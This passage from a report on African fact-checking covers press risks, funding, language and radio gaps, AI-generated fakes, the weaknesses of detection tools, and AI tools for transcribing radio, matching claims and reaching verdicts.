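The danger is greater in a war. In eastern DR Congo, 20 journalists told CPJ (2026) that violence, threats, detention and censorship had worsened since the M23 rebels began their advance, and many had fled. In South Sudan, Charles Lotara of 211 Check told Nyariki that limits on civic life make even routine reporting risky, especially on politics. Internet blackouts there also limit the claims a team can choose from, because posts stop while rumours keep spreading by word of mouth, which media monitors can't track. During the Tigray war, the Ethiopian government cut the region's communications, and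 fact-checkers struggled to reach anyone there who could confirm or deny a report.

Governments can also use the fight against false information to justify controlling the press. Cascais reports that the military governments of Burkina Faso and Mali have expelled foreign correspondents, closed media outlets and prosecuted journalists. Kenya's Media Council supports fact-checkers, but critics say the country's laws against spreading false information could also be used against unwelcome opinions. Dani Madrid-Morales, a journalism researcher at the University of Sheffield, told Cascais that ruling parties mainly want to stop negative information about themselves, whether or not it is false. He wants independent bodies to oversee such matters.

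A false-information law can influence which claims fact-checkers choose even if prosecutors seldom use it. Rating a ministry's figure "false" carries more legal risk than debunking a rumour of a footballer's death, because the ministry will dispute the rating and a court may have only the ministry's records to go by.

Fact-checkers still challenge the state where they can. In Nieman Reports, a journalist describes how police in Nairobi apologized after the journalist and an AFP colleague found that the police had used unrelated photos from old protests to search for people linked to violent demonstrations in 2023.

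### What the money is for

Pay, like fear, pushes fact-checkers toward easy claims. One Malian told Badji and colleagues that freelancers there earn a fee for each published check, so they prefer viral posts, which are quicker to check. If a recycled photo takes three hours to check and a budget claim takes three working days, the photo pays eight times as much per hour. He added that most Malian fact-checkers had trained in debunking social media posts and had little practice checking politicians' claims.

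Meta's money may well encourage this drift from politicians to viral posts, but fear, missing data and piece rates can produce it on their own. Researchers have often blamed Meta. *Fact-Checking Role Performances and Problematic Covid-19 Vaccine Content* (Riedlinger, Montaña-Niño et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with fact-checkers from six Meta-affiliated organizations in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, argues that platforms' policies and funding sustain the drift. But the organizations that Badji and colleagues studied in Mali and Ethiopia had drifted the same way, even though none was an IFCN signatory and so none could join Meta's fact-checking program.

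Donors' priorities may also affect which claims get checked. Badji and colleagues suggest that a funder may care most about Russian influence when the more urgent problem in Mali or Ethiopia is hate speech that feeds violence between communities. Funding for iVerify came with a mandate to counter election misinformation, and Tsetsura and colleagues classed 547 of the 1,093 articles they collected as political and only 51 as health-related.

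The mandate doesn't explain why the share of health articles varies. In Liberia, 35 of 109 articles dealt with health. In DR Congo, 4 of 224 did, while 32 dealt with sport, although the period included the mpox epidemic that the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in August 2024. The Liberian team came from a network of journalists formed in 2015 to counter Ebola rumours, while a university ran the Congolese site, which opened one day before a general election. Staff seem to check the kinds of claims they already know how to check. The researchers did not formally test whether their two coders agreed, but one person coded both countries, so the coding is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

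Within politics, the large parties get most of the attention. An essay in the Nigerian magazine The Republic argues that fact-checkers in the 2023 general elections often focused on claims tied to the dominant factions and left grassroots disinformation unchecked.

Tighter budgets have narrowed the range of topics further. In the IFCN survey, the share of organizations that checked anything on a topic fell for every topic in 2025. Seven topics have figures for both years: social issues, elections, public health, climate, history, media reporting and technology. Adding up the shares shows that the average organization covered about 5.5 of them in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025. Fact-checkers cut back more on peripheral subjects. The shares checking historical claims and climate science each fell by almost 20 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for social issues.

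Some of these changes may be deliberate, but the IFCN says it can't tell. The many elections of 2024 could explain why fact-checkers checked fewer political claims the following year, but not why they checked fewer climate claims. An organization can protect coverage of a subject by giving it its own desk, as PesaCheck has done for climate and gender.

### The languages and channels that teams miss

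Ryan counts fact-checks in 70 languages worldwide. People in Africa speak roughly 2,000 languages, so even if all 70 were African, they would be less than 4% of the total. The share of people left out is smaller than the share of languages, because a few languages have tens of millions of speakers. Languages with fairly regular fact-checks include English, French, Arabic and Kiswahili, in which PesaCheck publishes. Ethiopian organizations also publish regularly in Amharic, Tigrinya, Afan Oromo and Somali, writing directly in those languages. Malian organizations write in French, and some then translate their articles into Bambara, Fulfulde, Songhay and Tamasheq. Most of the continent's languages have only occasional translations or no fact-checks.

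Translating fact-checks also comes too late to affect which claims get checked. A team that monitors French posts and translates the results into Bambara will reach more people, but it still won't hear the claims that started in Bambara. To hear those, it needs staff who listen in the language every day.

Closed groups are harder still to monitor because outsiders can't search them. Fact-checkers see only what members of a WhatsApp group pass on, often through a tip line. People who send in claims tend to have doubts already and know that the service exists. Someone who believes a rumour completely has no reason to ask about it, so the most convincing falsehoods may be underrepresented. In Sierra Leone, where iVerify worked with a radio network and met people face to face, 172 claims turned out to be true and 157 false. Tsetsura and colleagues suggest that this outreach may have brought in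 a wider range of questions than digital tip lines do.

Facebook was the source of 145 of iVerify's 224 claims in DR Congo and 82 of its 109 in Liberia. Tsetsura and colleagues take such figures to confirm that digital platforms are the main channels of misinformation in the region, but the data can't support that because Facebook was also the easiest place for the teams to look. The same problem affects the IFCN survey, in which 78.1% of organizations named Meta's platforms as a leading source of false content. More than half of those surveyed took part in a program that paid them to check posts there.

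In an Afrobarometer survey of 38 African countries, 59% of people got news from radio at least a few times a week, more than from any other source (cited in Ohamadike, 2026, *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*). In early 2023, only about 17% of Ethiopians and 35% of Malians used the internet.

A radio broadcast has no share count, and unless somebody records it, there is nothing left to check. Monitoring radio is also expensive. If a country has 50 local stations that each broadcast four hours of talk a day (invented figures), in perhaps a dozen languages, hearing all of it would take 25 people listening for eight hours each. A team of five will usually learn of a false claim on the radio only if a listener reports it.

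## What synthetic media adds to the work

Fact-checkers were behind before anyone could make a convincing fake video on a phone, and they heard little of what people said on the radio or in WhatsApp groups. Synthetic media could put them further behind in four ways. People could use AI to make false claims that nobody would otherwise have made, or to produce many versions of one claim. Each check could take longer, and people could dismiss real recordings as AI fakes.

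Synthetic media reduces the share of claims that fact-checkers can cover when it adds new claims or makes checks take longer. Extra versions of a claim mostly reduce the reach of corrections, because a correction attached to one version misses people who saw only another. When a politician calls a genuine recording fake, fact-checkers have one more claim to check, usually a difficult one.

Only the growth in AI-made claims is supported by solid data, and even those data don't show whether the total number of false claims grew or AI fakes replaced other kinds. Investigators have caught people using AI to mass-produce posts, but nobody seems to have counted how many versions of each claim there are. The evidence that checks take longer, or that people increasingly dismiss real footage, consists of expert accounts and single cases.

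### How many fact-checks involve AI

In the IFCN survey, 49.6% of the 137 responding signatories called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge to their work in 2025, and another 42.3% called them a moderate one. These are opinions from accredited organizations worldwide. Calculating what share of the work involves AI fakes requires the number of AI fakes checked and the total number of fact-checks, and few organizations publish both.

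At BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organization, 219 of 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5%, dealt with AI-made content, up from 108, or 8.35%, in 2024 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). Those figures imply that BOOM published about 1,290 fact-checks in 2024, so its total fell by about a sixth while its AI checks doubled. Its other checks fell from about 1,185 to 848. AI fakes may have crowded out other work, or 2024 may have been a busier year because of India's national election.

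Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports a steeper rise for Britain, from 4 fact-checks with suspected AI in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025. The charity published more than 643 fact-checks over the year, about 54 a month, so 27 would be half the total in an average month, though October may not have been average. For *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) tried to collect all the Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that raised the possibility of AI, and found 112. If 27 of those came from October, the other 14 months averaged about six each, so either October was exceptional or the two counts followed different rules.

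Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organization, tried to count AI-related fact-checks worldwide by searching Google's Fact Check Explorer, an index of published fact-checks. It found 160 from 2023, 578 from 2025 and 205 from 2026 by March (Ferreira, 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*). The rise is believable, but the counts look far too low. BOOM's 219 alone would be 38% of Lupa's world total for 2025. At the rate Ryan counted in early 2025, a full year would produce roughly 90,000 tagged fact-checks, and 578 is well under 1% of that.

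No African fact-checking organization, including Africa Check, PesaCheck, Dubawa and AFP's African desks, seems to have published the share of its work that involves AI fakes, as BOOM has. Nigerian fact-checkers instead publish year-end lists of notable fakes, which show that AI fakes are now routine there but not whether they make up 5% of the work or 40%. India's 20.5% is the closest figure from a poorer country, but it is only a rough guide because a far larger share of people are online in India than in Ethiopia or Mali.

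Even a good count of fact-checks would be a poor guide to what circulates. A team that can publish 24 checks a week publishes 24 whether the country produces 120 false claims or 180. Editors choose which claims to check, and a deepfake of a president makes a better story than another recycled flood photo, so the AI share may rise faster in an archive of fact-checks than on people's phones. The count can also understate the AI share, because it omits the most convincing fakes, which nobody recognizes.

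Fact-checkers are also often unsure whether AI was used. The article stated outright that someone had used AI in only 33 of the 112 British cases. It called this almost certain in 13 more, and used weaker wording or gave no estimate in the rest. Some of the 112 may be ordinary digital edits.

More AI-made items need not mean much more harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied the harm questions Cunliffe-Jones had developed for choosing claims, and judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause damage, mostly because the subject was trivial or too few people believed the claim. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 AI items as "slop", low-quality filler posted to attract clicks, such as pictures of the footballer Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) found that, among 91,452 misleading posts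 on X, the AI-made ones were more often entertainment than the others. A team that chose claims strictly by harm could ignore a good deal of this material.

### Recycled footage is still more common

The largest comparison of AI fakes with older kinds also comes from X. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted more than 150,000 posts whose images or videos had been challenged through Community Notes, where users write corrections and other users rate them. Of the images, 60% were miscaptioned, meaning real but falsely described, and 16% were made with AI. For videos, the shares were 76% and 13%. Software did most of the sorting, but the researchers agreed with it on about nine in ten of the 600 posts they checked by hand.

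The number of AI-made items rose throughout, with jumps after companies released new generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. AI-made images were about one and a half times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as in the whole sample, so a plain count understates their audience. X is probably a small part of what people see in Lagos and an even smaller part in Juba.

*Testing the fault lines* (Finlay, Makena and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in fake content sampled from elections in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal between 2022 and 2024. Its makers relied on real videos and photographs taken out of context, and on impersonation through fake accounts, stolen news logos, crude edits and AI voice recordings. In Kenya, where students in the study trusted the media more, fakes carried news branding more often. The researchers singled out the voice recordings as especially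 hard to verify. All four elections came before the video generators of 2025, so the mix of techniques may have changed since.

*Top misinformation trends on Nigerian social media in 2025* (Oluwafemi, 2025), a review of the year by the fact-checking desk of the newspaper TheCable, calls AI arguably the major trend of the year, but it also lists many fakes that needed no AI. In April, users blamed terrorists for a fire at a yam market in Plateau state, using a picture that had been online since March 2021. In October, a post presented a police rescue from 2019 as news. Other posts passed off a fire at a nursing school in Ghana, and gunmen seizing armoured vehicles in Burkina Faso, as events in Nigeria.

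### What the African fakes look like

Most of the African cases that fact-checkers have described in detail are Nigerian, and many are frauds. iAfrica, summarizing an investigation by Nigeria's FactCheckHub, describes manipulated videos in which the television presenter Kayode Okikiolu appears to endorse miracle drugs. "I was being used to mislead people," he told the investigators. A Facebook advertisement used a deepfake of another broadcaster, Olamide Odekunle, without her consent to promote a fraudulent trading platform, and it stayed up for weeks after users and journalists flagged it. Other advertisements used the face of the businessman Tony Elumelu to sell Ponzi schemes.

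*Meta's moderation gap*, the same investigation by the Nigerian newsroom ICIR, followed two nearly identical advertisements for wellness products, both with AI-made images of public figures. Meta quickly removed the one from Laut Product, a brand registered in India. The one from Eco Puzzling, which gave an address in Ajah, Nigeria, stayed up for days until its creator took it down. Two advertisements can't establish a double standard, but they do show that debunking or removing one copy can leave another running.

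Fake investment videos are often made from real footage. In September 2025 a video showed Peter Obi, the Labour Party's presidential candidate in 2023, promising viewers "7 million" every month from a platform called AfriQuantumX. The footage came from a speech he gave in May 2017. Another video showed the industrialist Aliko Dangote launching an investment scheme for Nigerians aged 30 and above, using footage from an interview he gave in Riyadh on October 28. TheCable debunked the video in English on December 16, and in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin two days later.

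Fraudsters also use AI to run scams in local languages. Anjorin's Dubawa article *Six AI-generated deepfakes that deceived Nigerians in 2025* describes sponsored TikTok videos in which animated characters offered easy loans in Yoruba and Hausa. People shared account details to get the money. Before generative AI, a swindler needed a Hausa speaker and an animator to make such a video in Hausa, so here AI plausibly created claims that would not otherwise have existed.

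Political fakes in the Nigerian lists include a cleric who appears to ask the government to put bandits' welfare in the national budget, and a quarrel between Presidents Bola Tinubu and Donald Trump that never took place. Several promote Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, a low-income country. TheCable's fact-checkers found accounts that regularly used AI pictures and videos to credit him with projects he had not carried out. They think these accounts helped make military rule more popular among young Africans, though a fact-check can't measure that.

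It is harder to tell whether election audio is AI-made. Besides the voice recordings in the four-country study, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes a Facebook clip in which Nigeria's minister for the capital supposedly threatened to kill electoral officers. GIJN calls the clip misleading, not AI-made, and a mimic or an edit can produce the same thing. ICIR's *What to expect in Nigeria's fact-checking space in 2026* forecasts that, before the 2027 general election, cloned voice notes in local accents will circulate in closed groups, where fact-checkers will find them late.

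### Many versions of one claim

The best evidence for mass production comes from a threat report on the misuse of AI models, which the AI company Anthropic published on September 10, 2026. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) describes two of its cases. One person in Kenya was producing posts that imitated ordinary citizens, in batches of exactly 50, ahead of the 2027 election. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used a model to write pro-Russian stories for a radio station that broadcasts daily, and to forge documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. The Central African Republic is a low-income country with few fact-checkers, and they cannot label a radio broadcast, the main use of the operator's output, as they could a social media post.

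One investigation can answer fifty versions of the same claim, but the correction is harder to deliver when those versions are spread across many posts. Suppose 100,000 people see a false claim in a single post, and a label on that post reaches a fifth of them, or 20,000. If the same 100,000 people instead see the claim across 50 differently worded posts with 2,000 viewers each, and fact-checkers find and label ten of them, the correction reaches 4,000 people, assuming each label still reaches a fifth of its post's viewers. Software that searches for duplicates works best on close copies, so rewording can easily get around it.

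These figures are invented, and the Kenyan posts were meant to fake popular support, which differs from repeating one false claim. So the Anthropic cases show that one person can now produce variants in bulk, but how often fact-checkers encounter these variants is unknown.

### How a fact-checker tests a suspected fake

In 2025, barely a week after President Tinubu opened a flyover in the Nigerian city of Lafia, a video on Facebook showed it collapsing. Dubawa's fact-checkers ran the video through deepfake detectors, but the results were inconclusive. A reverse image search then led them to a five-second video whose maker had disclosed the use of AI in the original caption. Looking more closely, the fact-checkers saw people and vehicles moving toward the falling structure and some figures merging into one another.

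Tracing the video to its source, the oldest method, settled the case, as it often does. Even a wholly generated video often has a first posting, and the person who posted it may say openly that it was generated. Many deepfakes also have a real original, because the faker has added a new voice and new lip movements to genuine footage. TheCable's staff found the sources of the Obi and Dangote videos by searching for still frames from them, using Google Lens for the Obi video.

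Fact-checkers can also trace the account that posted a video. TheCable followed a video of Tinubu to a TikTok account with 15,500 followers, where it found several more AI videos of the president making absurd announcements. A page like that gives a fact-checker most of the evidence needed for a verdict.

Fact-checkers also contact the person shown or look for an independent record of the event. A video of Obi reading a letter to Traoré had more than 136,000 views by late June 2025, but no press channel carried it, no news outlet reported it and none of Obi's aides confirmed it, according to TheCable. This method is good at exposing invented public events, since reporters would almost certainly notice if, for example, a president quarrelled with Trump in public. It is weak for private conversations, because a politician would also deny a genuine leaked tape.

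Visible errors still help fact-checkers identify fakes. The separatist leader Nnamdi Kanu has a distinctive mark on his face, and it was missing from two videos that seemed to show him in prison. In one, a server was dishing out food with an empty spoon. But ICIR's *AI-generated misinformation we debunked in 2025* (2025) reports that such flaws had "all but disappeared" by that year. What fact-checkers know about a person stays useful after the software stops making these mistakes. Dubawa's team doubted an audio clip of Traoré arguing with Trump partly because Traoré doesn't speak English in public.

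A few fakes carry a mark showing where they came from. SynthID is an invisible watermark that Google's tools build into the pictures, sound and video they generate, and Google has recently announced partnerships with OpenAI and Nvidia to spread such marks to more tools. Finding the mark is strong evidence that a file is synthetic, but a file without one may be real or may come from a generator that adds no mark. Wojciak and anlen write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) that such marks are still far from widely or consistently adopted.

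### Why detection software fails

Developers build a detector by training a model on many real and AI-made files until it can tell them apart by faint statistical patterns in fine texture, in how lips move against sound, and in the frequencies of a voice. Anything that blurs those patterns weakens the detector. Messaging apps and social media compress files, which discards fine detail. If someone plays a clip on one phone and records it with another, the copy also picks up room noise and loses the hidden data about where and when the file was made. Analysts have received an alleged WhatsApp conversation with Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, recorded this way, and footage of an Israeli strike on Tehran filmed off a monitor.

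Newer generators also leave fewer of the traces that older detectors learned to find. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialized detectors and three general-purpose AI models on 10,866 AI-made images from X and as many real but miscaptioned ones. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images posted in early 2023 and 39% of those posted in late 2025. Over the same period, the detection rate fell from 71% to 42% for another detector, BFree, and from 82% to 62% for the general-purpose model Gemma 3. False alarms on real images stayed about level. All six tools date from 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models may do better.

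An August 2026 test suggests that detection software still struggles with the most convincing fakes. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 16,038 AI-generated videos without knowing where they came from. For 633 of the videos, all five people who looked at them thought they were real. When these were paired with genuine footage, the detectors did about as well as chance at ranking the fakes as more suspect than the real videos. They also caught few of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 5% of real videos. The 633 videos are only about 4% of the total, but they are the ones for which fact-checkers most need software.

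False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 suspicious images are AI-made, about the share in BOOM's work. The most accurate tool in the X test, GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. It would therefore flag 11 of the 20 fakes and 12 of the 80 real pictures, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A fact-checker who relied on these alarms alone would soon call a genuine photograph fake. This is why Dubawa's articles compare several tools and add other kinds of evidence, though tools with the same weakness may all be wrong about the same image.

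Detectors do worse on people and places that were scarce in their training data. WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people use video as evidence, has collected examples. Its *Overview of TRIED* describes a video of a former president of Ghana, where WITNESS's experts warned that compression together with dark skin could lead the tools to a wrong result. The experts could reach no conclusion about a leaked conversation between well-known Nigerians because of its low quality, heavy compression and background music. In 2025 the languages missing from the training data included Khmer and dialects of Libyan Arabic. When the experts didn't know the language either, they had to rely on the tool's output and couldn't spot its errors.

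Many detectors also analyze only faces, which makes them useless for footage of an explosion or a burning village. For fact-checkers in Sudan or eastern DR Congo, that limitation may matter more than accent or skin colour. The evidence on faces and languages comes from remarks on individual cases, which make the direction of the gap clear but not its size. A useful test would be to forward real and cloned voice notes in Hausa, Lingala or Amharic through WhatsApp a few times and measure how often each tool errs.

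### WITNESS's help for the hardest cases

In March 2023 WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for files that newsrooms can't verify alone. Journalists, fact-checkers or human rights workers submit a file, and specialists in media forensics and AI examine it with their own tools. If doubt remains, they turn to other evidence, such as metadata, human analysis and the accounts that spread the file. WITNESS then explains the results and the limits of the methods in plain language so that the fact-checkers can publish them.

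When a recording seemed to feature the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the media, one team of specialists generated an AI copy of his voice and compared it with the recording. This method requires advanced skill and plenty of authentic speech to work from. A provincial governor in a poorer country may have too little of his voice online for anyone to try it.

According to WITNESS, partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases the Force received in its first two years. Audio made up 64% of cases, video 31% and images 5%, nearly the reverse of the mix in most detection research. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced tools available failed or gave unreliable results, and in a third the specialists turned to methods other than AI detection. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, an early form for new partners, describes the Force as handling some of the most difficult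 cases, so the failure rate should be lower on the fakes that turn up in an ordinary week.

The overview gives neither the total number of cases nor a turnaround time, although WITNESS calls the analysis timely. Its percentages fit a total of 36 or some larger totals. Even if the total were 360, Africa's share would be about 110 cases in two years, or between four and five a month for the whole continent. The missing turnaround times matter more, because a verdict on a leaked tape two days before a vote is far more useful than the same verdict a week later.

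To get closer to events, WITNESS connected local journalists with the Force during Ghana's 2024 election campaign. The Force's first regional version, which pairs local fact-checkers with forensic experts, is in Brazil, where it prepared for the October 2026 election, according to WITNESS's *Reality Check*. Africa sends the Force more cases than any other region but has no regional version yet, as far as is known.

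WITNESS used these cases to draw up TRIED, a benchmark for detection tools in the form of an unscored checklist. Developers are meant to check whether a tool works on noisy and compressed files, explains its results beyond a percentage, is affordable and usable for the people who need it, was trained on a fair range of people and languages, is kept up to date, and fits into a wider verification process. The question about access comes partly from Mexico, where free public tools gave contradictory answers about a picture of President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo. Better tools settled the matter, but few journalists could use them. TRIED would help a funder decide what to build, but it won't tell an editor which of two detection websites to believe when they disagree.

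### Real recordings that people call fake

In August 2025 an AI-generated video circulated in Nigeria in which President Tinubu appeared to threaten "full consequences" for citizens who called his statements AI-generated. It worked as both a joke and a fraud because Nigerians were already used to asking whether a clip was real.

Wojciak and anlen, who work with the Force, report that people increasingly mislabel genuine material as AI-made, and that this is growing even faster than AI manipulation. They give no figures, and because they see mostly contested files, their impression may not hold for the ordinary claims that reach a tip line. Still, they give good reasons why such cases take a lot of work. A fact-checker can prove that a video is fake by finding one clear trace of a generator, but proving that it is real requires building a case from the source, the place, the weather, other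 witnesses and the absence of any sign of tampering. Audio is harder still because an impersonator could have produced the voice even if AI didn't, so the fact-checker also has to show that the right person was speaking.

Software can add to the confusion. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video used as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters, because someone had blurred parts of it and circled a detail in red. Specialists had to explain that these were ordinary edits. A fact-checker with a free tool and no specialist might have called the evidence fake. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that the Morales recording was genuine by recognizing its speech rhythms and grammar. A comparable expert for a voice note in Nuer or Songhay would be hard to find in a day.

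This kind of doubt helps people who have something to hide. A minister caught on a genuine recording can claim it was made with AI, and the public may have moved on by the time anyone establishes the truth. Fact-checkers who avoid politics out of fear will be particularly reluctant to take up such a case, because proving the recording real would show that the minister lied.

### Whether checks take longer, and what that does to coverage

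Nobody seems to have timed AI-related checks against ordinary ones. ICIR's fact-checkers say that spotting a fake in 2025 often took forensic analysis, but the Dubawa and TheCable cases relied largely on searches and common sense, as checking a recycled photo does. The Community Notes data are mixed. AI-made videos took longer to get a first note, about 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 for miscaptioned videos, but once they had notes, raters reached agreement on 36% of them, compared with 30%. The average probably combines slop that a fact-checker can debunk in an hour with cases like a leaked voice recording that takes a week and ends as "inconclusive".

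The eight checkers in the invented team each finish three checks a week, so together they cover 24 of 120 claims, or 20%. If AI raised the number of claims by half, to 180, and slowed each checker to 2.5 checks a week, the team would complete 20 checks and cover 11%. The number of claims left unanswered would rise from 96 to 160 a week. More claims alone would reduce coverage to 13%, and slower checks alone would reduce it to 17%, so the growth in claims has the larger effect in this example.

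Both assumptions are debatable. At 2.5 checks a week, each check can take 16 hours, up from about 13. If a fifth of the checks involve AI, as at BOOM, and the others still take 13 hours, an AI-related check must take about 27 hours, twice as long. That is plausible for contested audio but much too long for AI slop. If AI-related checks instead took half as long as the others, the team would finish about 27 checks a week and cover 15% of the 180 claims.

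The figure of 60 extra claims is also doubtful because it treats all of them as worth checking. In the British sample, only 41% of AI-related items had a substantive potential for harm. If the same were true here, the team would face about 145 claims worth checking, and even at the slower pace its 20 checks would cover 14% of them. To return to 20% coverage of the full 180 claims, the team would need 36 checks a week, which at 2.5 per checker means 15 checkers instead of eight.

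## What AI tools do for fact-checkers

Few fact-checking organizations can afford seven more checkers, so many are trying software instead. In the IFCN's survey of its signatories, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work in 2025, and another 27.7% had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Signatories used AI most for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), and less for making images and videos (37.2%) or writing and editing (30.7%). The research figure is higher than the share that had integrated AI, so it must include organizations that only try a chatbot now and then.

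When asked what held them back, 54% of organizations named ethical or editorial concerns, 48.9% cost, 44.5% a shortage of reliable tools and 36.5% poor support for languages other than English. The last figure would probably be much higher among teams in Mali or South Sudan, because it includes organizations that work mainly in English and would have little reason to complain.

### From radio talk to a list of claims

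Software could help fact-checkers most with radio, because they hear so little of it now. Dubawa's parent body, the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) in Abuja, has built a tool for this, now called Dubawa Audio. *Unmasking "Fake News"* (Okewunmi, Akinremi and Anipah, 2023) describes an early version. A script records chosen programmes at set times, and Ajala.ai, a speech-recognition service for African languages, transcribes them. A language model then picks out sentences that make checkable claims, and a fact-checker reviews them. The developers recorded 390 hours of four talk shows, two in Nigeria and two in Ghana.

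In their test, the model caught 87% of the claims, and 88% of the sentences it flagged were claims. These scores are weaker evidence about radio than they seem, because only 250 of the 2,244 claims in the data came from radio. The other claims, and every example of a sentence that was not a claim, came from ClaimBuster, a collection of sentences from American presidential debates. The data therefore included no ordinary radio chatter.

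More than a quarter of the sentences in the data were claims, but the share on a phone-in show must be far lower. If it were 5%, the model would, at the same error rates, catch 44 of the 50 claims in every 1,000 sentences and wrongly flag 41 other sentences, so nearly half its alerts would be false. The model would still save a lot of work. If an hour of talk contains 600 sentences and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each flagged one, three or four people instead of 25 could cover the invented country's 50 stations.

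That estimate assumes accurate transcripts. In one of the developers' own examples, the software produced "Article did not pick Wicket as his running mate" when the speaker had named Atiku and Wike, two of Nigeria's best-known politicians. Fact-checkers most need names to be right, and anyone searching the transcripts for claims about Atiku would miss this one.

Other developers are also building transcription tools. The Nigerian newsroom ICIR found that OpenAI's speech model Whisper needed technical adjustment before reporters could use it, and that Google's service was complex and costly (JournalismAI, *ICIR*). It built its own tool, NativeAI, which transcribes recordings and translates them into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba (TheCable, *ICIR launches Nigeria's first native AI to transcribe, translate audiovisuals*). The startup Intron's speech recognition platform now covers 23 African languages,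 including Amharic, Wolof and Nigerian Pidgin (TechCabal, *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages*). Neither Dubawa nor ICIR seems to have published an error rate for its transcripts, so editors can't tell how far to trust them without listening to the recordings.

### Matching a new claim to an old check

A fact-checker saves most time by finding that somebody has already checked the claim. Keyword search often misses a claim that people have reworded, so newer tools use sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then measures how closely two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

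similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths, so identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. A reader sends in "Drink ginger water and you can't catch Ebola", which becomes (2, 1, 2). The archive holds a check titled "Ginger does not prevent Ebola", represented as (2, 2, 1), and another titled "No Ebola cases confirmed in Nairobi", represented as (1, −2, 2). Each list has a vector length of 3, so the software divides by 3 × 3 = 9. The ginger check scores (4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9 = 0.89, and the Nairobi check scores (2 − 2 + 4) ÷ 9 = 0.44. If the team has set the cut-off at 0.8, the software shows only the ginger check. Someone still has to confirm the match, because "ginger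 eases the symptoms of Ebola" might score almost as high and need a different verdict.

Embeddings could let a new team in Goma draw on ten years of checks from Nairobi or Lagos, but only if the embeddings work across languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18,256 claims in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For the half of the test about health, native speakers translated the same claims and World Health Organization documents into every language. The study scored six embedding models on how well they ranked the relevant documents, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

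One of the best models scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages when it searched only documents in the claim's own language. Its scores fell to 0.23 and 0.11 when it also had to find the same documents in the other languages. A search for a claim in Wolof may therefore miss the English article that would settle it. These were health documents, so the scores are only a rough guide to searching an archive of fact-checks. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) studied that task directly and also found that most models did worse on non-English input.

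A decades-old keyword formula did better on average than all six embedding models tested at finding the sentences relevant to a claim in African-language news and culture articles. A team with no money for AI loses little by using ordinary search for this task.

### Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

Language models are good at judging a claim when they have the right document. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested models from 2024 on 600 statements, half of them true, with 100 from each of six world regions. Given the correct article, the models were right more than 98% of the time. With only a Wikipedia search tool, they did much worse, and the gap between richer regions and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined was wider than with no tool.

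For the false statements, the "correct article" was AFP's own fact-check. A journalist had already found the evidence, made the calls and written down the answer, so the 98% figure measures reading comprehension. Today's models search the open web far better than those of 2024 searched Wikipedia. But they can't find documents that aren't online, such as the supplementary budget laws that Africa Check could not locate for its check on Kenya's deputy president.

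Azime and colleagues also tested verdicts. A model received a claim and a document, and had to decide whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with these percentages of correct verdicts:

| Subject and material supplied | English | Average of ten African languages | Lowest African language |
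|---|---|---|---|
| Health, document only | 88.3 | 82.5 | 77.4 (Wolof) |
| Health, document with key sentences pointed out | 83.2 | 78.6 | 73.9 (Wolof) |
| Culture and news, document only | 97.5 | 79.6 | 69.2 (Zulu) |
| Culture and news, document with key sentences pointed out | 97.5 | 81.9 | 71.2 (Swahili) |

The health rows give the fairer comparison, because the claims are the same in every language. The gap there is only about five or six points. In the other half, each language has its own claims, so part of the 16-to-18-point gap may come from an easier English set. Differences in difficulty between the sets would also help explain why the model did badly in Swahili, even though Swahili has far more text online than the other nine languages.

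Pointing out the key sentences lowered the health scores. The researchers found that it made models more cautious, so they wrongly supported fewer claims but more often answered that there was too little information. Fact-checkers would probably accept that trade-off.

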